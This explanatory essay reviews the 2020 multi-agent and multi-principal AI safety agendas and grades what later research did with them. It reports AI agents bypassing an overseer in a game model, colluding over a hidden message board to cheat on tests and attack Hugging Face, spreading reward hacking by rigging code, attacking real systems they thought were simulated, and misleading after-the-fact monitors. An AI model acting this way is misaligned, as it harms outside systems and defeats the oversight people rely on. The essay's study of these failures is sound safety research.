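# The 2020 Research Agendas on Multi-Agent and Multi-Principal AI Safety, and What Came of Them

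## What the 2020 agendas asked for

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of harm caused by interactions between AI systems. Multi-principal AI safety is the study of AI systems that answer to several people or organisations at once. Single-agent alignment, a larger and better-known field, aims to make one AI system do what its developer or user intends. In 2020 two research agendas set out work on problems that single-agent alignment does not cover. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorted 29 research directions by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved. Six months later, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on how humans and machines can improve their joint welfare.

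### Why loyal systems can still collide

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. A well-aligned system serves its principal's interests, but this doesn't resolve conflicts between principals. For example, a buyer can still get a bad deal when the seller's lawyer is honest, skilful and devoted to the seller.

In a hypothetical example, two haulage firms let AI systems book their loading slots at the same port. Each system can hold back, booking only the slots its firm needs, or grab, booking spares in case of delay. Dafoe and colleagues used the payoffs below, with Firm A's first, for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The port setting is added here as an illustration.

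| | Firm B's system holds back | Firm B's system grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A's system holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Firm A's system grabs** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Firm B's system holds back, Firm A gets 1 by holding back too and 1.5 by grabbing. If Firm B's system grabs, Firm A gets −0.5 by holding back and 0 by grabbing. Firm A does better by grabbing in both cases, and the same is true for Firm B. So both systems grab, and each firm gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got if both had held back. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect. Neither system has disobeyed or misunderstood its owner. Making either one more faithful to its owner would not help, because it would then grab more reliably.

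Changing how the two systems deal with each other would help. If the firms use the port every week, each system can hold back for as long as the other does and retaliate when it does not. Or one system might commit to holding back if, and only if, the other holds back. In this literature, a commitment binds one's future action in a way that others can rely on. The port authority could also change the payoffs by charging for unused slots.

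Real conflicts have more complicated causes than a two-by-two table can show. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing suffering on a vast scale, lists five that could draw capable agents into a fight that leaves both worse off. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and each has a reason to bluff. They may have no way to bind themselves to a settlement. One may mistake a harmless act for a hostile one and punish it. They may have already made incompatible commitments. Finally, an agent may lack any motive to reach agreement, or even be disposed to harm others as an end in itself. Only this last cause looks like a failure of alignment, since the other four can arise between systems that serve their principals perfectly well.

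Sufficiently intelligent systems might still fail to strike a bargain to avoid the waste, even if they foresee it. Bargains depend on what each side can find out about the other and on what each can credibly promise, and it isn't obvious that intelligence alone supplies either. The group acknowledges that some very smart people disagree with it on this point, and it does not claim to have made the full case.

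### Extinction, and who delegates to whom

Andrew Critch was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger was at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. They focused on human extinction rather than other catastrophes because extinction is fairly concrete and people broadly agree it would be bad. This focus is useful in a document about many principals because nobody knows quite what it would mean for an AI system to be aligned with a large group of people who disagree. Most of them do want to stay alive, so survival is a minimum goal that does not depend on resolving their disagreements.

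"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" calls an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans could then stop or reverse the transformation. A prepotent technology is misaligned if humanity could not survive it. It need not be a single machine with a single maker. In one of the paper's scenarios, Group A deploys a powerful system that manages a machine-learning development platform but lacks one key ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system acquires the missing ability from that algorithm and becomes prepotent. The combination was unplanned, so no one has tried to align it.

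Critch and Krueger described the relation between humans and AI systems as delegation, in which humans hand over a task. They preferred this term to "alignment" because it is easier to apply to groups. Calling several AI systems aligned leaves it unclear whether each must suit its own principal or whether their combined behaviour must suit everybody.

On the human side, delegation requires comprehension, instruction and control. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do, and instruction is the ability to convey what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. The paper compares this to a chief executive, Alice, managing an employee, Bob. Alice needs a rough idea of what Bob can do, and she has to tell him what she wants. If he starts behaving erratically,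 she must be able to cancel his building pass or fire him.

The other axis is the number of human stakeholders and AI systems, always with humans first, so "single/multi" means one human stakeholder and several AI systems. A company or ministry can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. ARCHES distributes its research directions across the two axes as follows.

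| Category | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single (one human stakeholder, one AI system) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi (one human stakeholder, several AI systems) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single (several human stakeholders, one AI system) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi (several human stakeholders, several AI systems) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Seventeen of the 29 directions involve more than one person or more than one system. Still, the lists get shorter as the situations get more crowded, and the shortest belongs to the situation in which Critch and Krueger expected the world to find itself. (The zero marks a place where they added no new direction and discussed how methods for controlling one system carry over to several.)

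ARCHES uses an argument about incentives to explain why researchers should work on cases with several people and several AI systems, even though making one system reliably serve one person is still hard. If someone finds a way for one person to delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will soon be several principals, because outsiders will want a share in controlling something so consequential and the people who built it may disagree about what to do with it. There will also be several systems, because the builders can make money by selling copies and rival groups, having seen that such a system is possible, will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger named this the multiplicity thesis. It implies that the world may have very little time between solving the one-to-one problem and facing the many-to-many one.

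Critch and Krueger thought it wise to work through many-to-many delegation in technical detail before society becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They offered this as a value judgement rather than a prediction. One could accept the preceding argument and still think preparation can wait, because people with good AI systems might solve their coordination problems through ordinary politics. Critch and Krueger gave one hopeful precedent and one gloomy one. The Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals came only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, while the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms. Fourteen years is quick for diplomacy, but it would be too slow for a failure that unfolds in less than an afternoon. A few historical analogies are thin evidence either way, and Critch and Krueger did not claim to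 know which would hold.

Critch and Krueger regarded alignment as the first and simplest prerequisite for everything else, and they expected research on one-to-one delegation to help research on the harder cases. But they also worried that a breakthrough in one-to-one delegation could lead companies to release many systems at once, each built for its own customer and none designed to handle interactions with the others. Those interactions would then cause harm unless research on many-to-many delegation had kept pace. Critch later said this worry was about half of the motivation for a follow-up post, which scored existing research areas by helpfulness and neglect.

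ARCHES does not rank its 29 research directions, and Critch and Krueger said so in the preface. They discussed how work in each direction might backfire, and warned that the case for some directions might run directly against the case for others. If researchers later ignored one of the directions, that is weaker grounds for criticism than if ARCHES had called it a priority.

### Joint welfare as the aim

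*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had eight authors. Allan Dafoe, the lead author, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The other seven worked at the AI company DeepMind, one of them also at the University of Waterloo. They had a first draft in August 2019 and prepared the final text for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

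"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" defines Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper keeps the definition narrow so that the term doesn't also cover neighbouring ideas such as trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. The definition takes the agents' preferences as given. Getting a machine to have the preferences its owner intends is a "vertical" problem with one clear principal, and the paper mostly leaves it to alignment researchers. Cooperative AI focuses mainly on "horizontal" problems, in which the preferences of several principals all count.

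They grouped the research under four capabilities and illustrated each with self-driving cars. Understanding means taking account of what other agents believe, want and can do. A car drives better if it can tell that another driver is urgently trying to cross several lanes, or that a pedestrian looking at a phone has not noticed it. Communication covers whether the car can read a police officer's wave and warn the vehicles behind it of debris on the road. In the example for commitment, car A is trying to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and car B is willing to make room only if A can guarantee that it will not stay in B's lane.

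The fourth capability is institutions, the formal or informal rules and norms that structure how agents deal with one another. The examples involve whole populations of drivers. One is a congestion charge set to maximise human welfare. Another is a navigation app that directs drivers in a way that improves traffic overall, while still giving each driver a reason to keep using it.

Dafoe and colleagues criticized existing AI research most sharply for the games it relied on. Its famous successes were in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. Much other multi-agent work used games of pure common interest, where nobody has a reason to lie. Dafoe and colleagues called for more research on the many situations in between, which they described as mixed-motive because the parties' interests partly agree and partly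 conflict. Problems of trust, deception and commitment arise only in these situations, which seem to make up most of ordinary life.

Dafoe and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that the field gave disproportionate attention to pure conflict. The first is that most simple games contain some common interest. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two choices each, counting only how the players rank the outcomes, and the great majority are of this kind. This is weak evidence of how often each kind of game occurs in the world. The second, a count of citations, is stronger. Machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers directed around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on purely conflicting interests, against 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers. The sorting relied on keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", which Dafoe and colleagues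 called a rough proxy, but the gap is wide enough that a fair amount of misclassification would not erase it. They also acknowledged a respectable reason for the focus on conflict, which is that two-player games of pure conflict are unusually tractable.

Dafoe and colleagues saw some urgency in their proposal. Cooperation depends on inherited vocabularies, norms and protocols, and they worried that society would fill up with AI systems whose ways of interacting were poor and hard to change later.

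They also considered what might go wrong if the research succeeded. One danger is exclusion, where agents who cooperate better with each other can do more harm to outsiders, as when online reputation systems help criminals trade. Collusion between firms is a commercial example, and pricing algorithms might manage it without any explicit communication between the firms. The other danger is coercion, which uses much the same skills as cooperation. An agent that understands another's needs also understands its weak points, and one that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

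Dafoe and colleagues answered with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave the world better off. They argued that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and that mutual gains in coercive skill roughly cancel, as when two chess players both take lessons and stay evenly matched. They added that larger cooperative structures have tended to win out over smaller, rivalrous ones in evolution and in human history. The cancelling argument seems the weakest, because it needs both sides to improve together and, by their own account, works best where coercion only moves wealth around and destroys nothing. Critch and Krueger had raised a bleaker form of the exclusion worry, in which AI systems become good at coordinating with one another while methods for coordinating with humans lag, and people lose their place in productive work.

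### A third agenda, and how the three differ

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) appeared in January 2020, before either of these agendas. It laid out research for the Center on Long-Term Risk on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation among advanced AI systems, or among people who use them. These failures include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. The agenda draws as much on the study of war as on machine learning. It also gives a precise test for a two-player social dilemma. Let R be the payoff to each player if both cooperate and P the payoff if both defect. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. Then R must exceed both P and S, 2R must exceed T + S, and either greed (T − R) or fear (P − S) must be positive,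 or both. At the port, both equal 0.5. Cases with only one of the two also pass the test, but are milder. Which one is present matters in practice, because reassurance can remove fear but does not reduce greed. Clifton's technical proposals mostly concern bargaining and the credibility of promises and threats.

The three agendas were written for different readers. Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for AI researchers who had some interest in existential safety and wanted to know where to begin. Dafoe and colleagues addressed the AI field as a whole and hoped to draw in economists, political scientists and biologists who had studied cooperation for decades. Clifton labelled each section with the disciplines it called for, from public policy to formal epistemology.

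The agendas' aims divide most clearly between averting catastrophe and raising joint welfare. ARCHES is about extinction, and Clifton's group cares most about conflict that could produce enormous suffering. The Cooperative AI agenda mentions nuclear war and pandemics, but its basic measure is whether the parties end up better off, so even a smoother merge on the motorway counts. That measure probably made it the easiest of the three to present at a machine-learning conference. The same research result can also be good by one agenda's standard and bad by another's. If two AI systems learn to strike deals quickly and their owners profit, that is progress in Cooperative AI, at least if it harms no outsiders. It might be a step backwards by the standard of ARCHES if the deals become too fast or too intricate for any human to follow.

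The authors knew of one another's work and did not treat it as competition. Dafoe and colleagues cited ARCHES in a footnote as a safety agenda that partly stressed cooperation, and thanked Critch for comments. The Center on Long-Term Risk pointed to both later documents as evidence that people with no special focus on suffering had reasons to want AI systems to be more cooperative.

### Judging what came of them

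Four grades describe what happened to each problem by the end of 2026. A problem is *sustained* if researchers have worked on it continuously in its original form. It is *reframed* if they have worked on a changed version, for instance because language models replaced the kind of agent that the original problem assumed. It is *continued elsewhere* if researchers in another field have pursued it independently of the agenda. It is *dormant* if there has been little or no work on it. The grades describe research activity, so a problem can be sustained for six years and remain unsolved.

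Even a lot of later work on an agenda's topics would not show that the agenda caused it. Critch and Krueger expected researchers to pursue many of their directions for reasons that had nothing to do with existential safety. Their first direction, making the workings of AI systems transparent and explainable, was already an active field, and the tools they cited for looking inside neural networks dated from 2015 and 2017. Dafoe and colleagues traced their subject through decades of research on multi-agent systems and noted that Sarit Kraus had argued for studying mixed-motive problems in 1997. They claimed to add a shared vocabulary and a reason for scattered researchers to talk to each other, and the effect of these contributions is hard to isolate.

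Better evidence of influence would be a statement from the people influenced, or an organisation that would not otherwise exist. There is some evidence of this kind from GovAI, whose page on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* credits the paper with inspiring the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation. GovAI has an interest in the paper's reputation because Dafoe worked there, but its claim is specific and the foundation could easily contradict it.

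Overlapping authorship is weaker evidence. The foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, who include Clifton and three of the eight people who wrote the Cooperative AI agenda (Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson). Some of the same people therefore kept working on the subject, but it is harder to say whether they did so because of the 2020 documents. Leibo, for example, had already published experiments on social dilemmas between learning systems in 2017.

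## One person directing many AI systems

A company that runs a thousand AI agents on its own work can lose track of what they do together, even though it has no rival principal to bargain with. Critch and Krueger devoted directions 13 to 20 to this single/multi case. They worried that badly coordinated machines might pollute or use too much energy while each does its own job properly, and that unexpectedly well-coordinated machines might gain enough leverage to bargain with states or large corporations.

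Critch and Krueger rejected treating the whole collection as a single large agent, which would reduce the problem to single-agent alignment. They argued that this hides the hard parts, which are dividing up responsibilities and deciding how much autonomy each unit should have. They counted systems as separate when connections within each system are fast and connections between them are slow.

### The eight directions and their grades

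| Direction | What it asked for | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 13. Rigorous coordination models | A mathematical theory of teams that share one goal | Reframed |
| 14. Interpretable machine language | Messages between AI systems that humans can understand | Reframed |
| 15. Relationship taxonomy and detection | Ways to classify and spot relationships between AI systems | Reframed |
| 16. Interpretable hierarchical reporting | AI "middle managers" whose reports humans can read | Continued elsewhere |
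| 17. Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning | Layers of AI systems that put questions to overseers, ideally with humans at every level | Reframed |
| 18. Purpose inheritance | AI systems whose creations go on serving the original purpose | Reframed |
| 19. Human-compatible ethics learning | Good conduct derived from a basic principle such as loyalty | Dormant |
| 20. Self-indication uncertainty | AI systems that allow for being one of many copies, or being in a test | Reframed |

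No research direction is rated "sustained", mostly because the agents changed. In 2020 the typical multi-agent experiment trained small neural networks from scratch in a simulated world. By 2026 the agents were language models that could write, plan and use tools before an experiment began.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that a single agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximises expected utility. In Direction 13, Critch and Krueger called for a counterpart for teams that included messages and norms, the rules that members follow for the group's sake even when breaking one would help in a particular case. They suggested building on an existing model in which several units pursue one goal and each sees only part of the world. The later theorems discussed below are narrower and concern whether one particular safety property survives when agents form a group.

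For direction 14, Critch and Krueger proposed that a human should occasionally try to read a message between two machines and penalise the system heavily if the message made no sense. They also warned that training for messages that satisfy human readers may produce messages that please those readers but mislead them. Language-model agents mostly write to each other in something close to English, so the problem is now whether their messages stay readable and honest. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warned that training agents to work under other agents rewards brevity, which may make their messages harder to monitor.

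Direction 15 is subtle because the same behaviour can fit several relationships, which the words "cooperative" and "competitive" don't distinguish. If Alice insists on reviewing Bob's newsletter before it goes out, she may doubt his judgement or his loyalty, or she may trust him completely and want others to know that she approved it. Critch and Krueger thought even failure in this direction would be informative, because relationships too complicated to manage would be a reason to build at most one very powerful system. Later researchers mostly studied particular ways for groups to go wrong, which is useful but doesn't provide a taxonomy of relationships. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines misalignment that emerges when agents work together, and *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo,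 Bellina and colleagues, 2026) traces it to conformity.

Directions 16 and 17 both concern hierarchy. Critch and Krueger feared that companies and governments would skip careful oversight if it cost too much, and a chain of AI managers writing readable reports would make it cheaper. Companies did build chains of AI agents, with one agent assigning work to others, but they did so to get more work done. Readability has mainly been a recommendation. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, includes legibility, interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

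Direction 17 would ideally put a person at every level of the hierarchy, which would preserve jobs and skills and leave somebody to punish if things went wrong. In practice, AI systems now do much of the overseeing. Anthropic, for instance, uses classifiers to block dangerous actions by its coding agent. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) also identifies a theoretical obstacle to the accountability that Critch and Krueger hoped for. It proves from a set of axioms that, once the combined autonomy of a group of humans and AI agents passes a certain threshold, no rule can assign all the responsibility for an outcome while also limiting each member's share to what that member caused and could have known.

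In direction 18, a system has a heritable purpose if the systems it creates also serve that purpose, much as a subsidiary might serve its parent company's mission. Critch and Krueger included systems created by accident. In their view, researchers could either build AI that never creates descendants or show that the right purpose carries over to them. Both approaches need a workable definition of "creating a descendant", which did not exist. In early work, researchers imagined programs that prove theorems about their successors. The closest later work is on training, and measures how far a weaker supervisor's judgement carries over to a stronger learner. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) adds conditions under which a judgement about care passes to a new network and survives further learning, though only in a small, finite model world.

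The same paper is also the closest work to direction 19, which asked whether decent behaviour towards humans might follow from something like loyalty to whoever allowed the system to exist. The paper builds on Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that machines should relate to humans as a mother does to a child. One paper in November 2026 is not enough to change the direction's status from "dormant".

### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

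Critch and Krueger listed some problems that a person would have in controlling many systems, and left it to the reader to find research directions that might solve them. Even if each agent in a group can shut down safely, it may not be safe for all of them to shut down at once. One doctor can safely take a day off sick, but a hospital would be in trouble if all its doctors did so on the same day. Shutting down only some of the agents can be even worse. Taking off is normally safe for a pilot, but it would be very dangerous if all the air traffic controllers had just walked out. It is also unclear what it means to shut down a system that can first send a copy of its code to another machine.

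Researchers say that safety does not compose, meaning that a group can lack a safety property that every member has. They were slow to study this formally for control. When Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond wrote *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026), they knew of only one earlier paper on whether groups of agents accept human correction. That paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), found that in some special cases an agent typically asks for human oversight more often when it is less sure which game it is playing.

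An agent is corrigible if it lets humans oversee, correct or stop it. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised in 2017, an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch it off. An agent that is unsure whether the action is good has a reason to wait, since the human may know better. If its estimate of the action's value has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratically the human chooses, the agent prefers to wait when

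|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

Doubt makes the agent more willing to wait, and an unreliable human makes it less so.

Agrawal and colleagues then added a second agent. In their example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by its own AI agent, and one marketing manager oversees both. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them, and the joint profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ = 1 in every case. The manager has β = 1, so the limit for waiting is 0.5. Each agent expects less than that from its own campaign, so it would wait if it were the only agent.

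The table gives what each agent expects, with Agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, Agent 1 expects 0.39, but it could expect 0.41 by launching. Once Agent 1 launches, Agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 now expects −0.10, but would expect −0.18 if it went back to waiting. Both agents have bypassed the manager, and each expects a worse outcome than if both had waited.

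Waiting is unattractive because the manager might run only Agent 2's campaign, which Agent 1 expects would lose money. When Agent 2 is certain to launch, Agent 1 must choose between a mixture of the two campaigns and Agent 2's campaign alone, rather than between its own campaign and nothing. Launching changes the outcome by 0.4 times the gap between the two campaigns' values, and Agent 1 expects this change to be about 0.38. Sharing the budget also reduces Agent 1's uncertainty, which lowers the limit for waiting to 0.16. The expected change is above that limit, so Agent 1 is confident enough to launch without asking.

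If the two profits added up, the other agent's contribution would cancel out of every comparison, and corrigible agents would stay corrigible in groups of any size. But small departures from addition are enough to break this result. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action is under the limit of 0.5, but a fixed bonus of 0.15 when both agents act puts it over that limit.

The model has two agents and one overseer, who knows the true payoffs but sometimes chooses badly. The agents move at the same time, cannot talk to each other, and have the same true payoff as the overseer. Their beliefs are fixed and known to both. This last assumption is strange, because each agent knows that the other holds the opposite view of both campaigns but learns nothing from it. The model also assumes that an agent can override the overseer's kill switch. With full certainty and a perfectly rational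 overseer, waiting would never be worse than the alternatives. The result proves that testing agents one at a time cannot guarantee a corrigible group. It doesn't show how often real groups would fail, and language models may not reason much like players in a game.

### A million safe operations

Even when the parts don't interact, large numbers are demanding. Critch imagined some AI operation happening a million times, where a single failure could be catastrophic. If each operation is safe with probability *p* and failures are independent, all of them are safe with probability *p* multiplied by itself a million times. To be just 55% sure that nothing goes wrong, we need

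*p* = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994,

or about 99.99994%. That allows one failure in roughly 1.7 million operations. A system that is 99.99% safe sounds impressive, but it would fail about a hundred times.

Copies of one model share their weaknesses, though, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. At the extreme, either all million operations fail or none do. Then the chance that all are safe is *p*, and 55% safety for each operation would be enough to meet Critch's target. Correlation makes it easier to have no failures, but it also makes operations more likely to fail together. If each operation is 99.9999% safe, the expected number of failures in a million operations is one, whether or not they are correlated. With independent failures, there is a 37% chance of none and a chance of about one in 100 million of more than ten. With perfect correlation, there are almost certainly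 none, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that all million operations fail.

Correlation between failures reduces the risk if one failure is enough for catastrophe, but increases it if the danger lies in many failures at once. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and each is off sick one day in a hundred. If their illnesses are unrelated, they will essentially never all be away together. If they always get ill together from the same canteen, all 100 will be away one day in a hundred.

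Anderson thinks AI developers underestimate this kind of risk. Many agents may work in the same codebase or read the same website, and anything there that makes one copy misbehave could affect the rest. Evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal would not rule this out, because the situation itself can trigger the misbehavior. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

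### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote an outside account of the agents' behaviour, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

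About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

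The agents were quite well organised. One became a coordinator and sent around a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep out of each other's way, though they sometimes came into conflict. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments that would help only the others, occasionally after heavy pressure from "recruiters". Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to spread, more than 90% quickly took part. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, and also mentioned that the research was useful to the group and would help "peers".

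The evidence is mixed on whether the group corrupted agents that would otherwise have behaved well. Anderson pointed out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been unusually easy to persuade. OpenAI had also turned off monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals. But the group reached milestones that METR thought a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has, and this looks like an example.

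OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to each other. If so, training in a commercially useful kind of obedience also led them to obey agents they shouldn't have. Agents can also cooperate too little. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, agents with conflicting goals sabotaged each other.

The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact confidential material. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

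### How cheating spreads

Unlike an incident, a controlled experiment can show what would have happened to the same agents without the message board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The honest options were to submit correct code and fail, or to report the fault. Agents could also cheat by writing code rigged to pass, which their instructions forbade.

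In the main model tested, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, with each submission marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures show how quickly the assumption of independence breaks down. Take four agents who each cheat 7% of the time. If they act independently, all four will cheat about once in 42,000 tries. Now suppose one goes first and the other three see its cheat accepted. All four will then cheat about once in 17 tries. (This is only a sketch, since it combines rates from different experiments.)

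Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one that was almost always marked as rejected. The label did matter, since a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggested that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, but also considered the simpler explanation that it shows them a method that works. Both explanations probably apply, because the copying of rejected cheats supports the second and the effect of the labels supports the first.

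In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence in their instructions, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

The habit also carried over to new problems. When agents moved to a second problem with an empty record within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the gap nearly closed, at 39% compared with 32%.

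To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This is weaker evidence than the small-team comparisons, because after the start the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

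Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents cheated despite them.

Results also differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so contagion is not inevitable. But other researchers had earlier found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks with a single faulty test, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work.

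### Am I in a test?

Direction 20 concerns an AI system's uncertainty about whether it is running in a test, in real use, or on a hacker's computer. Critch and Krueger thought this uncertainty could make the system more careful. A system that might be in a test has a reason to obey a shutdown command, because its developers might never release it if it disobeys. A system that might be on a hacker's computer has a reason to hesitate before disabling part of the electrical grid. And a system that knows it has many copies can consider what would happen if they all made the same choice, just as a voter might consider what would happen if all of a candidate's supporters stayed at home. They also warned that a system able to recognise tests could behave well only in tests.

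In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. It later concluded that it had trusted those statements too much.

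The most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also reran the incident from various points with stronger hints that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model decided after a long investigation that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

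These cases resemble direction 20 only in that a system's behaviour depended on whether it believed its surroundings were real. The models got the idea of a simulation from their instructions rather than forming it themselves. Each run involved a single model with no contact with other agents, so reasoning about copies played no part. Strictly, these are cases of one person with one system. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it acknowledged that the harm might be real, so more uncertainty would not have been enough unless it also gave that possibility proper weight.

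Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But separate AI monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them, too, to classify the environment as simulated.

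## Many people directing one AI system

When several people share one AI system, they have to decide what it should do before it can serve them faithfully. Critch and Krueger devoted directions 21 to 25 to this multi/single case. They pictured the people as a committee whose members might come from rival companies or governments that had agreed to run one powerful system together instead of racing to build their own. They hoped sharing would also make the system safer, because each member could block risks that only another member wanted to take.

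### Five directions for committees

| Direction | What it asked for | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 21. Privacy for operating committees | A way for overseers to discuss an AI system without the system acting on what they said | Dormant |
| 22. Modelling human committee deliberation | AI that predicts what a committee would decide after a longer discussion | Reframed |
| 23. Moderating human belief disagreements | Help for overseers who disagree about facts | Reframed |
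| 24. Resolving planning disagreements | Plans that people can accept even though they still disagree | Reframed |
| 25. Shareable execution control | Control over a running system, divided among several parties | Continued elsewhere |

Direction 21 concerns a committee member who suspects that the system is misaligned. The member may be afraid to propose a shutdown, since the others might refuse and the system might learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop. Critch and Krueger suggested borrowing from research on fairness, which has produced algorithms that avoid discriminating on a trait such as race. A system could similarly ignore the committee's private discussions, even if it came across them. But nobody would then notice if those discussions leaked. The grade is tentative because researchers have kept improving the tools for privacy and fairness, though apparently not for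 this purpose.

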